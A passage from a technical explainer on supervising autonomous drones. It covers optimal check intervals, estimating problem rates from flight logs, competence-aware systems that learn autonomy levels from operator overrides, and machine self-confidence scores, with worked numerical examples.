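The formula assumes that every check reveals any problem, but a tired operator may look at a wrong altitude and miss it. If a check reveals a problem with probability q, and each miss is independent of the last, the average time a problem goes unnoticed rises from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2). If operators spot 80 percent of problems at each check, the optimal interval is about 18 percent shorter than if they spotted them all.

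A more serious limitation is that the least-cost rule assumes that cost grows steadily with time. This is realistic for a drone photographing the wrong field, which wastes the same amount of money every minute, but not for a drone drifting towards a mast, where the cost is close to zero until the collision and enormous afterwards. For problems like the drifting drone, the interval should be no longer than g − r, even if the least-cost rule gives a longer one.

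### How often a supervisor should sample

In 1970, Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level automation scale, worked out a more general version of the least-cost rule. In this version, a supervisor samples a process, resets the controls using the best information available, and then decides how long to wait before sampling again. The information becomes less accurate as it ages, so the controls suit the process less and less. Sheridan's method is to consider what a future sample might reveal and how much better the controls would then be, average over the possibilities, and weigh this benefit against the cost of sampling. Statisticians call this a preposterior analysis because it estimates the value of information before anyone has collected it.

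The least-cost rule is a simple case in which the aircraft either has a problem or does not, and a check ends the problem. Sheridan's version also covers gradual drift. Suppose the wind pushes a drone at random, so that its average squared distance from its intended line grows by v every hour after a check. Each unit of squared distance costs k per hour. The average squared distance over an interval of length T is vT/2, and the least-cost interval is √(2c/(kv)), the same formula as before with kv in place of λd.

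*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) tested how close people come to the best strategy. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how far ahead each prediction should run. The task penalized each sample and the squared error of their predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal. They weren't responsible for an aircraft, so fear of being blamed for a crash can't be the whole explanation for excessive checking. A better estimate of the aircraft's competence may not lead operators to check less often unless they also see the interval calculated from it.

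### A worked example with easy and hard stretches

This invented example shows what a more detailed estimate can and can't achieve. A drone spends 80 percent of its flying time on easy stretches, where it has 0.005 problems per hour, and 20 percent on hard ones, where it has 0.08, for an overall average of 0.02 per hour. The company will accept a 1 percent chance of a problem in each unattended interval.

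If the company knows only the overall rate of problems, the operator following the risk-limit rule checks the drone about every 30 minutes everywhere. The chance of a problem in each interval is then 3.9 percent on hard stretches, almost four times the limit, but only about 0.25 percent on easy ones. With separate estimates, the operator can leave the drone for about 2 hours on easy stretches but must check every 7.5 minutes on hard ones.

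The table adds results for the least-cost rule, assuming that a check costs $1 and an unnoticed problem costs $400 per hour. It also shows how many problems are noticed too late if the margin g − r is 10 minutes. All totals are per 100 flight hours.

| Rule and estimate | Easy interval | Hard interval | Checks | Total cost | Problems caught too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit, overall rate | 30 min | 30 min | 199 | $400 | 1.3 |
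| Risk limit, separate rates | 2 h | 7.5 min | 199 | $400 | 0.4 |
| Least cost, overall rate | 30 min | 30 min | 200 | $400 | 1.3 |
| Least cost, separate rates | 1 h | 15 min | 160 | $320 | 0.9 |

Under the risk-limit rule, making separate estimates for easy and hard stretches doesn't reduce the total number of checks. The number of checks per hour is proportional to the problem rate, so the extra checks on hard stretches offset the reduction on easy ones. In practice the total might change by a check or two, because a stretch seldom ends exactly when an interval does. The total time that problems go unnoticed also stays the same, so the cost doesn't change.

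The least-cost rule saves money. On easy stretches, the problem rate is a quarter of the overall rate, so the interval between checks doubles. On hard stretches, the rate is four times the overall rate, so the interval halves. The number of checks and the cost of unnoticed problems both fall by 20 percent.

Whether moving the checks makes the flights safer depends on the recovery window. With a 10-minute window, a check every 7.5 minutes catches every problem on the hard stretches in time, and late discoveries fall by more than two thirds with no extra work. With a 30-minute window, moving the checks makes the flights less safe, because a check every 30 minutes would have caught practically everything, while 2-hour gaps on easy stretches let through about 0.3 problems per 100 hours. A company with a 30-minute window should use the separate rates but cap every interval at 30 minutes.

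The operator also has to know which kind of stretch the drone is on. If they mistake a hard stretch for an easy one and leave the drone for 2 hours, the chance of a problem is about 15 percent, compared with 3.9 percent if they had used the overall rate. Separate estimates therefore do harm if the labels are unreliable, and an operator who is unsure about a stretch should treat it as hard.

### When the problem rate is not constant

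A battery is the clearest exception to a constant rate. The risk of it running out in the next minute rises from almost zero when it is full to certainty when it is empty, so the sensible limit is a deadline. In NASA flight tests of a small electric aircraft, Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach continuously predicted the remaining flying time and set off an alarm when it fell below two minutes, so that the pilot would begin to land. A second alarm depended on the battery's charge.

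The deadline is much earlier for a drone far from its landing site. Suppose it has 90 minutes of battery left, is 50 minutes from the site and must arrive with 10 minutes in reserve. It has 30 minutes to spare, but if it is flying away from the site, each minute uses one minute of battery and adds another to the return flight, so it must turn back within 15 minutes. If taking control takes 2 minutes, the operator has to check within 13, and sooner if there might be a headwind on the way back.

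Weather changes the rate more gradually. The risk-limit rule still works if the operator adds up the expected problems minute by minute and checks before the total reaches −ln(1 − p). Suppose a storm is approaching and the rate will climb steadily from 0.005 to 0.08 per hour over the next hour. With a 1 percent limit, the operator could leave the aircraft for about 2 hours if the rate stayed at its current level, but for only about 27 minutes under the forecast. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models self-driving cars in a similar way, with a rate of disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) that changes over time and an adjustment for how far the cars drove.

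Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) gives a version of the least-cost rule for changing failure rates. It treats checks as so frequent that they form a continuous flow, and finds the flow with the lowest cost. When the loss grows in proportion to the delay, the best number of checks per hour at any moment is √(λd/(2c)), where λ is the failure rate at that moment. If the rate quadruples as the weather worsens, the operator should check twice as often. Keller also gives a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown, much as it is for a company with a new aircraft and no flight records. This schedule makes the worst possible outcome as mild as possible.

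Viscolani (1991), in *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon*, found that textbook versions of Keller's problem that stop at a fixed time, as a flight does, usually have no best schedule. They count the cost of checks only when a failure occurs before the end, so late checks add too little to the expected cost to stop them from becoming ever more frequent. Viscolani's remedy is to cap the total number of checks. Counting the cost of every check, whether or not a failure occurs, also works.

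Clustered problems are harder to handle because the rate depends on what has already happened. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* examined monthly counts of disengagements by four companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. After adjusting for mileage and a steady trend, the counts for Waymo and Pony AI varied two to three times as much as they would if problems were independent, while those for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as expected. Clustering could explain the extra variation, but so could a few months on unusually difficult roads.

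Problems can cluster because one makes another more likely. A drone that has misjudged its position, for example, may then choose a bad route and misinterpret its camera images. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in AI agents that write software, in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*. Their model has a baseline incident rate, which each incident raises by an amount that fades with time. In 78 coding sessions held out for testing, it predicted errors better than a model that ignored earlier incidents. Those sessions contained only 52 incidents, and the labels were provisional. The model is easy to adapt to drones, but they may not behave like coding agents.

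Suppose that a drone normally has 0.005 problems per hour, and that each problem raises the rate by 0.1 per hour, an increase that halves every 20 minutes. If the operator accepts at most a 1 percent chance of a problem while the drone is unsupervised, they could normally leave it for 2 hours. Straight after fixing a problem, they should come back within about 6 minutes. An hour later, if nothing else has gone wrong, they could leave it for about 58 minutes. An operator without a computer could approximate this by checking every few minutes after a problem and waiting longer each time the drone is fine.

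Yan and colleagues also let a program learn when a person should take control and when to hand it back. In simulations, the program did better when it tracked recent incidents. That version also did better than permanent control by either the person or the AI. Yan and colleagues assumed that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, but an operator who looks at a drone once an hour may find it back on course and not know that it happened to survive two problems. Each check should therefore include the log of events since the previous check, because a drone that looks fine now may have just become much riskier to leave.

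## Estimating ability from flight records and operator interventions

Most of the interval rules require the problem rate λ, which a company can estimate by dividing the number of problems in its flight logs by the hours flown. The calculation is easy, but it is harder to decide what counts as a problem, which hours to group together and how much of a good record is luck. Some researchers have instead tried software that learns from operators' reactions and asks for more autonomy where they rarely object.

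### From a log to a problem rate

An analyst first has to make the definition of a problem precise enough that two people would find the same problems in the same log. For a pipeline drone, a problem might be any event in which it strays more than 50 metres from its corridor, is on course to land with less than its battery reserve, or stops and does not resume until somebody sends a command. The company should write this definition before anyone reads the logs, because it is easy to excuse an awkward event afterwards.

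The analyst then sorts the flight hours by level of autonomy, software version and any conditions likely to matter, such as wind and terrain. In the earlier worked example, combining easy stretches (0.005 problems per hour) with hard ones (0.08) would give an overall rate of 0.02, which is too high for the easy stretches and too low for the hard ones.

Suppose a drone's log lists three problems in 1,000 easy hours. The best single estimate is 0.003 problems per hour, but with so few problems, a worse drone could have had the same record by chance. A cautious company therefore also calculates a 95 percent upper bound, the rate at which a drone would have three or fewer problems in 1,000 such hours only 5 percent of the time. Here it is 0.0078 per hour, more than twice the estimate.

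### When nothing has gone wrong

If a new aircraft's log shows no problems, dividing zero by the hours flown gives a problem rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, recommends a rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

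The same "rule of three" works for flight hours. If problems occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). This equals 5 percent when λn is about 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To support a rate of 0.005 per hour, a company needs 3/0.005, or 600, problem-free hours in the relevant conditions, and more hours if any problems occur.

| Problems in the log | Upper bound after n hours | Hours to support 0.005 per hour | Hours to support 0.08 per hour |
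|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 600 | 38 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 950 | 59 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1,260 | 79 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1,550 | 97 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 2,100 | 131 |

A drone that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. If its true rate is 0.005 per hour, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 600 hours without a problem. Even a drone five times better, at 0.001 per hour, would pass only about 55 percent of the time. Ten identical drones can fly 60 hours each instead, as long as they run the same software in the same conditions.

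If an operator accepts a 1 percent chance of a problem while looking away, the bound allows 20 minutes unattended for every 100 problem-free hours. The operator can therefore look away for 12 minutes after 60 such hours and for 2 hours after 600.

### How cautious to be

Sorting the log by conditions raises the upper bound on the problem rate. Suppose a company has 600 problem-free hours, divided equally among five kinds of weather. For future flights with the same mix, the overall bound is 0.005 per hour. Each kind of weather has only 120 hours, so its own bound is 0.025. Averaging the five bounds also gives 0.025, five times the bound from the pooled log. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the rule of three makes the answer more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent. An analyst who needs an overall rate should calculate it from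 the whole log.

Pessimistic estimates can also misdirect an operator's attention. If a new drone has flown 30 hours without a problem and an old one has had 30 problems in 1,000 hours, the upper bounds on their problem rates are 0.1 and about 0.04 per hour. An operator who goes by these bounds will check the new drone more often than the old one, although nothing in the new drone's record suggests that it is worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds may backfire in this way when people use them in further predictions and decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

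In a Bayesian alternative, the analyst states which problem rates were plausible before the flights and updates them with the log. Suppose that experience with similar drones suggests about 0.01 problems per hour, and that the analyst gives this experience the same weight as 100 flight hours. After 300 problem-free hours with the new drone, a standard form of this calculation gives an average estimate of 0.0025 problems per hour and an upper bound of 0.0075. The rule of three alone would give a bound of 0.01. The smaller upper bound is reliable only if the comparison with similar drones is sound, and a manufacturer has an interest in choosing a favorable comparison.

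The least-cost rule should use the average estimate, but the upper bound is safer for setting a maximum interval meant to protect people on the ground.

### What spoils a record

The rule of three needs independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, part of a statistics textbook, points out. A software update can change that probability. If every update resets the count, a company that flies 200 hours a month in a given condition and updates its software monthly can never support a claim that the rate there is below 0.015 per hour. It might reasonably keep the old hours when an update affects only the camera, because the navigation and stabilising loops have not changed. After an update to the route planner, the company would need new hours or at least a good reason to think that the new planner is no worse.

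New conditions, such as the first icing of winter, also call for fresh hours.

Operators also know least about how the aircraft performs in hard conditions, where they most need to know, because hard hours accumulate slowly. If 20 percent of flying is on hard stretches, 600 flight hours include only 120 hard ones. Even if no problems occur in those 120 hours, the lowest problem rate they can support is 0.025 per hour, and reaching 0.005 would take 3,000 flight hours in total. The hard hours in a log may also be the milder ones, because companies cancel flights when the forecast is very bad.

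Operator interventions leave another gap in the record. When an operator redirects a drone drifting towards a mast, nobody learns whether it would have turned by itself. Analysts cannot simply delete these events, because operators tend to step in when trouble looks likely, and deleting the events would remove many of the worst moments.

The uncertainty can be large. For example, a 600-hour log might contain one clear problem and 12 early interventions. The problem rate is 0.0017 per hour (one problem) if the drone would have coped every time the operator intervened, and 0.022 per hour (13 problems) if it would never have coped. With a 1 percent limit, and before adding any upper bound, the lower rate allows about 6 hours between checks and the higher rate about 28 minutes.

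A company can narrow this range by recording each early intervention separately, with the time, the aircraft's planned next action and the operator's reason. Reviewers can then judge whether the planned action would have worked, perhaps by replaying the event in a simulator. On test flights over empty ground, the company can also ask operators to wait until the aircraft reaches an agreed safety margin before stepping in, so that more of its own recoveries appear in the log. Waiting like this would be reckless over a town, so the evidence would again come mainly from easy places.

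### Learning from the operator's reactions

Competence-aware systems learn mainly from the operator's interventions. Basich, Svegliato, Zilberstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account and describes a car that finds a parked truck blocking its lane and cannot see whether anything is coming the other way. The car can wait, edge out for a better view or overtake, and it must also choose how much to involve the person on board.

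It has four levels to choose from:

- With no autonomy, the person drives.
- With verified autonomy, the car asks for approval before each manoeuvre.
- With supervised autonomy, it acts while the person watches, ready to take over.
- With unsupervised autonomy, it acts without needing anyone to watch.

How the person can react depends on the level of autonomy. At the verified level, they can approve or disapprove a proposed manoeuvre. At the supervised level, they can override the car by braking, accelerating or steering, and if they do nothing, the software records that as well.

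The system stores each operator reaction as a labelled example, along with the situation, the manoeuvre and the autonomy level. A machine-learning model uses these examples to estimate how likely each reaction is next time. At first it treats all reactions as equally likely. If the operator overrides 2 of 40 supervised overtakes in clear daylight, the estimated chance of an override in those conditions falls to roughly 5 percent, while it may stay high at night.

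The software plans a whole route by minimising the expected total of three penalties: one for the journey itself, one for operating at each autonomy level and one for the burden on the person. In one simulation, the burden penalty was 10 units per manoeuvre for full human control and 1 for supervision, plus another 10 if the person had to override. If q is the chance of an override, supervised autonomy has an average burden penalty of 1 + 10q, which is lower than that of full human control whenever q is below 0.9. With these values, the software would choose supervised autonomy over handing over control even if the estimated chance of an override were 80%. That makes sense only because the simulation assumed that the person always completes the manoeuvre successfully after an override. An aircraft designer would have to add a penalty for overrides that come too late.

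### Asking before trying a higher level

The designers begin with a list of autonomy levels that the software may use in each situation. If the software calculates that a level outside the list would be better, it must ask the person for permission to add it. Under this "gated exploration", it may consider only levels next to one already on the list. For example, a car that has rarely been overridden while overtaking in clear daylight might ask to overtake unsupervised in those conditions only.

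Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if it never uses a level that the person would not allow. They prove that a system that starts level-safe stays so under gated exploration, because it adds a level to its list only with the person's permission. The proof does not establish that the person's limits are safe.

They also prove that the system eventually settles on the right level in every situation, under several assumptions:

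- Every combination of situation and manoeuvre keeps coming up.
- The person's reactions follow a fixed pattern, apart from some random variation.
- The software can reach the right level through a series of steps, each of which the person would permit.
- Once further feedback has almost no value, the software stops exploring and uses the best level it has found.

The theorem describes what happens as feedback grows without limit, so a drone company cannot use it to work out how many flights it needs. The second assumption also fails whenever operators change their minds about an aircraft, as they should after an update. The "right" level here means the level with the lowest expected cost if the software could predict the person's reactions exactly, which may differ from what the vehicle can actually do.

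### Results in simulation

Basich and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars with simulated people. In a navigation task based on roads around Amherst, Massachusetts, the simulated person had set rules about when to object. Different versions followed the rules 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time and otherwise reacted at random. Another version started at 60 percent and improved by 10 percentage points per journey, to imitate someone getting to know the car.

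In all four cases, the software reached the right level in every situation it could encounter. The person who was 80 percent consistent gave about twice as much feedback as the more consistent people. On one fixed route, the car cut its average cost after fewer than 40 reactions, partly by choosing roads where it would need less help. Without the method, interventions kept increasing at a steady rate.

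The parked-truck task took slightly more than 100 reactions, because the researchers set a stricter condition for trying the unsupervised level. Some situations never arose, so the software never learned the right level for them. Likewise, a drone's software would not learn the right level for heavy icing if the drone had never flown in it.

The gate was also simulated. The program added the unsupervised level when the estimated chance of an override fell below 15 percent in the navigation task or 5 percent in the truck task. By the rule of three, 60 supervised manoeuvres without an override would support the 5 percent threshold, which is a low standard for an aircraft. A drone that made one such manoeuvre per hour and failed at 5 percent of them would have 0.05 problems per hour. That is ten times the rate of 0.005 per hour that 600 hours without a problem would support.

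### Finding what the model leaves out

Operators often react to conditions that the software's model leaves out. Suppose a drone's model includes wind speed but not glare, and its operator overrides low passes over water when the sun is low. These overrides appear random under the model, so the software may request help on every low pass.

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) treats this apparent randomness as a possible sign that the planner is missing a relevant feature. The program looks for situations that have come up many times but in which it still cannot predict the person's reaction. It then searches the sensor data that the planner has been ignoring for a feature that separates approvals from objections. If adding that feature improves predictions on held-out test data, the planner starts to use it. In the paper's example, a robot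 gets equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals for opening closed doors. Once it takes door size into account, it finds that the person always approves opening light doors and always disapproves of opening heavy ones.

They tested this on a simulated robot delivering packages around a campus. The robot learned the right level of autonomy in nearly all situations when its start and destination varied. But when it repeated one journey, it never learned what mattered at crosswalks, because it crossed only one and saw too little variation. A drone that inspects the same pipeline every day would have the same problem if the company later moved it to another route.

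Basich, Svegliato and colleagues ran a similar simulation of 200 journeys in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*. The improved robot found all four missing features, including the time of day, which stood in for pedestrian traffic, which it could not measure. The ordinary version was at the right level in about 93 percent of situations, hardly more than at the start. Most places on the campus had no obstacles, and the remaining few percent contained nearly everything the robot needed to learn. In a small test with a physical robot, the program learned that the person let it open push doors but not pull doors, and the robot then took a longer path through push doors only.

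Real people were harder to predict. Basich and colleagues examined overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype autonomous car. Nearly all the correlations between overrides and the features in the car's model were weaker than 0.4, and the strongest was about 0.55. Some were positive for one driver and negative for the other, so a company with several operators could not assume that one person's overrides predict another's.

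### Versions for aircraft and several operators

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes software that takes the operator's current state into account. In one simulation, a drone photographs four places, and its operator, who also helps other drones, may be available, partly available or busy. The original method averages over these states, so the operator's help seems unreliable for no reason. That method learned the right level of autonomy in 78 percent of situations, while the new version learned it in all of them.

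In a separate comparison, the researchers gave both versions full knowledge of the right levels. The new version reduced the penalty for using the operator's time from 143.7 to 24.4 units. Its photography score also fell, from 260.0 to 212.6, because the operator was usually at least as good as the aircraft at taking pictures. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily the designers weighted the operator's time. With their weighting, the total score, which is the photography score minus the penalty, rose from 116 to 188.

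More recent aviation work has changed what the software responds to. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes levels of autonomy that adapt to how reliable the sensors are and how engaged the pilot is, with an interface that tells the pilot about unreliable sensors. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) concerns drones whose operators temporarily take control. In another line of work, which includes *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), the machine assesses its own ability to make decisions.

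### Learning what people allow

A competence-aware system learns what its operator will permit, so an operator who misjudges the aircraft passes that error on to the software. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be".

Sometimes this makes the software too cautious. In the parked-truck example, the car may be waiting safely, but the person overrides it because drivers are queuing behind it. One of the simulated people takes control in bad weather even though the weather does not affect the simulated car. The software then learns to hand over control in conditions it could have managed, and the person spends time driving unnecessarily.

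The opposite error is more dangerous for an aircraft. An operator who is looking at pipeline images cannot override a bad manoeuvre they do not see, and the software may count the lack of an override as approval. Suppose 10 percent of a drone's low passes are unsafe, and the operator watches 40 percent of all passes and overrides every unsafe one they see. The software records overrides on only 4 percent of passes. That is below the 5 percent gate in the truck simulation, so the drone could move to unsupervised passes even though one in ten is unsafe. No later overrides would correct the mistake, because the model includes no interventions at the unsupervised level. At the very least, the software should ignore the lack of overrides during periods when the operator was not watching.

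Basich and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that people have knowledge the vehicle lacks. A robot that cannot detect black ice can still learn to stay under supervision where a person keeps overriding it. The researchers also wanted to avoid using an arbitrary performance score as the threshold for competence. They address mistaken feedback by assuming that the person understands the system well enough to stop it from attempting anything it cannot do. They suggest achieving this through training before deployment, standard criteria for feedback and expert knowledge of the system. If the person makes mistakes at first but later becomes consistent, the software will still converge.

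This answer deals with inconsistent operators better than with operators who are consistently wrong. The simulated person who started at 60 percent consistency was learning to follow rules the researchers had defined as correct. A real operator might instead become steadily more confident in a drone that has succeeded by luck. Training would help, but the trainers need to know what the aircraft can handle, which is what the company was trying to find out. In the campus study, Basich and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail in practice, and say they are investigating a signal people could use to tell the software they are unsure.

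A company can test whether its operators check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which concerns software agents, warns that if people approve everything as a formality, the true level of autonomy is higher than the official one. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals, and planting proposals that look harmless but contain a serious error, blocked from taking effect. A drone company could do the same in a simulator by proposing a route that cuts through a no-fly zone. If operators approve most such routes, their approvals don't justify raising the drone's autonomy level.

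*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework for software agents in which a skill moves to a higher level of autonomy only with both evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation. The skill moves down automatically when quality drops. By contrast, gated exploration, as Basich and colleagues define it, only adds levels to the permitted list, although the software can choose a lower level if overrides become common.

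The stricter arrangement suits aircraft well, and flight logs could supply the evidence. An operator's approval would count only if the upper bound on the problem rate also met the company's limit. After 600 problem-free hours, for example, the company might leave a drone unsupervised for 2 hours at a time. If the drone then had a problem, the bound would rise from 0.005 to 0.0079 per hour, and the software could automatically cut the interval to about 76 minutes.

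## Having the aircraft predict how a flight will go

Flight records cover only conditions an aircraft has already flown in, and the next flight may combine a heavier camera, a longer leg and a crosswind for the first time. Before take-off, software can simulate the planned mission many times with that day's wind and payload and report the outcomes. The value of this form of self-assessment depends on its calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match the results of real flights.

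### Machine self-confidence and its five factors

Researchers call this kind of report machine self-confidence. It is a calculated estimate of how well a system can perform a task to a required standard, allowing for uncertainty about its surroundings, its own state and the limits of its software. In early versions, experts assigned the confidence values by hand for every situation. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues automated the calculation in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which they set out most fully in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*.

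FaMSeC has five factors because a mission can fail for different reasons. A pipeline drone's software may misread the operator's request, use a poor model of the wind or choose a bad route. Even with the best possible route, the mission may still fail because the task is too hard.

| Factor | Question | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How good are the results that the current plan is likely to produce? | Working |
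| Solver quality | How does the plan compare with one from a trusted, slower planner? | Working |
| Model and data validity | Does the software's model of the world match what the sensors record? | A version for ground robots |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the operator's wishes into the right goals? | Proposed only |
| Past experience | How have this system and similar ones done on similar tasks? | Proposed only |

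*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reported methods for only two factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. Both methods assumed that every earlier step had gone perfectly, for example that the software had fully understood the user. In 2024, Conlon and colleagues, working with ground robots, added a model-quality factor, which compares a robot's observations with its predictions. User intent is harder to assess because nobody has a straightforward way to check that a mathematical description of a task covers everything the user cares about. For a drone company, the most important gap is the lack of a method for past experience, because without one FaMSeC does not yet use the flight log.

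The software measures solver quality by comparing its own plan's simulated results with those it would expect from a trusted planner with more computing time. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, those that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a trusted one that looked 25 ahead. A drone's planner might likewise look far enough ahead for a straight pipeline but not for a town.

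The outcome score is hard to interpret without the solver score. In another truck simulation, the planner stopped before it had found a good plan, and the outcome score fell to its minimum. An operator who saw only that score would have concluded that the delivery was hopeless, even though the truck only needed more time to plan.

### Scoring the simulated flights

The original outcome assessment added up the rewards the planner earned in each simulated run. Rewards are numbers that designers adjust until the software behaves well, and they mean little to anyone else. Generalized outcome assessment replaces them with results an operator can recognise, such as the battery charge at landing or the number of sites photographed.

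The software first simulates the flight many times, with some random variation in each run. It then ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each a whole number, z. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable outcome, z*. If P(z) is the share of simulated flights that end with outcome z, the software calculates two totals:

U = the sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over every outcome at or above z*

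L = the sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over every outcome below z*

U grows when good outcomes are likely or far above the minimum, and L grows when bad outcomes are likely or far below it. The extra 1 in U ensures that an outcome exactly at the minimum still counts as a success. The software takes the logarithm of the ratio U/L and passes it through an S-shaped function, which simplifies to

score = (U − L)/(U + L).

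The score is −1 if every simulated flight falls short of the minimum, 0 if the two totals are equal, and 1 if every flight reaches the minimum.

Suppose an operator wants a drone to visit at least three targets, and the simulated flights give a 0.2 chance of visiting two, a 0.5 chance of visiting three and a 0.3 chance of visiting four. Three targets add 1 × 0.5 to U and four targets add 2 × 0.3, so U is 1.1. Two targets are one short of the minimum, so L is 1 × 0.2, or 0.2. The score is (1.1 − 0.2)/(1.1 + 0.2), or about 0.69.

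### A simulated aircraft in two winds

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied the method to a simulated 2.6 kg fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025). They had in mind small military aircraft such as the Raven, whose operators may have only ten days of training and little idea of how the aircraft copes with bad weather.

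The aircraft's software used a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the aircraft's next state from its current state and the next control action. To train it, the researchers recorded 40,000 one-minute flights in the Gazebo simulator, with the controls moving at random. The network learned to predict position, speed, attitude and battery charge up to ten seconds ahead. During a mission, the planner used these predictions to compare many sequences of control actions, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again a second later.

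Each mission lasted 60 seconds and had six targets. The aircraft had to pass within 25 metres of a target to count as visiting it. The battery started full, with enough charge for about a minute at full thrust. The researchers simulated 25 flights in still air and 25 in a constant wind of about 7 metres per second, and looked at three outcomes.

| Outcome | Calm: average (standard deviation) | Windy: average (standard deviation) |
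|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The aircraft visited a similar number of targets on average in calm air and in wind, but it almost always visited three in calm air and anywhere from none to four in the wind. For a minimum of three targets, the score was therefore 1 in calm air and close to 0 in the wind. For a minimum of four, it was very low in both.

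Conlon and colleagues suggest translating the scores into words for operators. Scores above 0.5 become "very good" confidence, those from 0.2 to 0.5 "good", those around 0 "fair", and those below −0.5 "very bad". An operator who asked whether the aircraft could finish with at least 40 percent of its battery would get "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind. An operator who asked whether it could reach the first target within 20 seconds would get "very good" in both conditions.

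Wind makes a light aircraft less capable, but how much this matters depends on what the operator needs from the flight. An operator who cares only about reaching one target quickly could fly in either wind, while one who needs to reach three should wait for calm air or accept roughly even odds.

The study did not test whether the forecasts were calibrated, which would have required a second set of flights to see how often missions with a "very good" score succeeded. The paper describes the 25 flights in each wind as running in Gazebo, which had also supplied the training data, but its diagram of the method shows them coming from the learned model. If they ran in Gazebo, the results show how the aircraft performs in that simulator and do not test how well the learned model forecasts a whole mission.

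The three outcomes did not include whether the aircraft stayed in the air. The planner's rewards also put little weight on this, with 10 for reaching a new target and 0.01 for hitting the ground. An operator deciding how long to look away would need a separate score for crashes and other problems.

### Why the score is not a probability

In the worked case, the chance of visiting at least three targets is 80 percent, while the score is 0.69. The "very good" label would therefore apply to a mission that fails one time in five. With six targets and a minimum of three, a score of 0.69 is compatible with any chance of success from about 58 to 94 percent. The chance is about 58 percent if the drone visits either all six targets or only two, and about 94 percent if it visits either exactly three or none.

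The score also depends on how the designer ranks the outcomes, even when the forecast is the same. Suppose a drone must land with at least 40 percent of its battery, and the simulation gives an 80 percent chance of landing with exactly 40 percent and a 20 percent chance of landing with 30 percent. If each percentage point is a separate rank, the lower result is ten ranks short, so L is 2, U is 0.8 and the score is −0.43, which counts as "bad" confidence. If the designer groups the charge into bands of ten points, the lower result is one rank short and the score is 0.6, which counts as "very good".

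*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* justifies the weighting by arguing that a high chance of barely succeeding may not deserve high confidence. That makes sense for battery charge, where landing with 39 percent is much better than landing with none. The paper also describes a simpler score that ignores distance and uses only the odds of success. In the worked case, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2 and the simpler score is 0.6. Adding 1 to that score and halving the result gives the probability of success, 0.8.

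Operators setting an unattended interval should have the plain probability of a problem, because the interval rules depend on it. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, proposed reporting competence as a probability, for example "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes". Their world model starts from a single real observation and forecasts many complete trajectories, each slightly different. The share that succeeds estimates the probability of success. A company could show the weighted score beside this probability as a guide to how bad the failures would be.

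Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The 2024 ground-robot paper by Conlon and colleagues uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is "fair", while 0.5 on the aircraft study's scale is the border between "good" and "very good". The formula printed in the 2024 paper also seems to lack a logarithm. It applies the S-shaped function directly to U/L, which is never negative, so the score could not fall below 0.5 even if every simulated run failed, although the accompanying text describes a score that approaches 0 in that case. For the worked case, the printed formula gives 0.996. Adding the logarithm gives 0.85, equivalent to 0.69 on the scale from −1 to 1.

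### Rare failures and wrong models

Twenty-five simulated flights are enough to show that wind drains the battery, but too few to estimate how often rare failures happen. If one flight in 100 ends in a crash, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the 25 will, and the score for avoiding a crash would then be a perfect 1. By the rule of three, 25 flights without a failure support only the claim that the chance of failure is below about 12 percent per flight. Because each flight lasts one minute, that is an upper limit of 7.2 failures per flight hour, which is far too high to leave the aircraft unsupervised.

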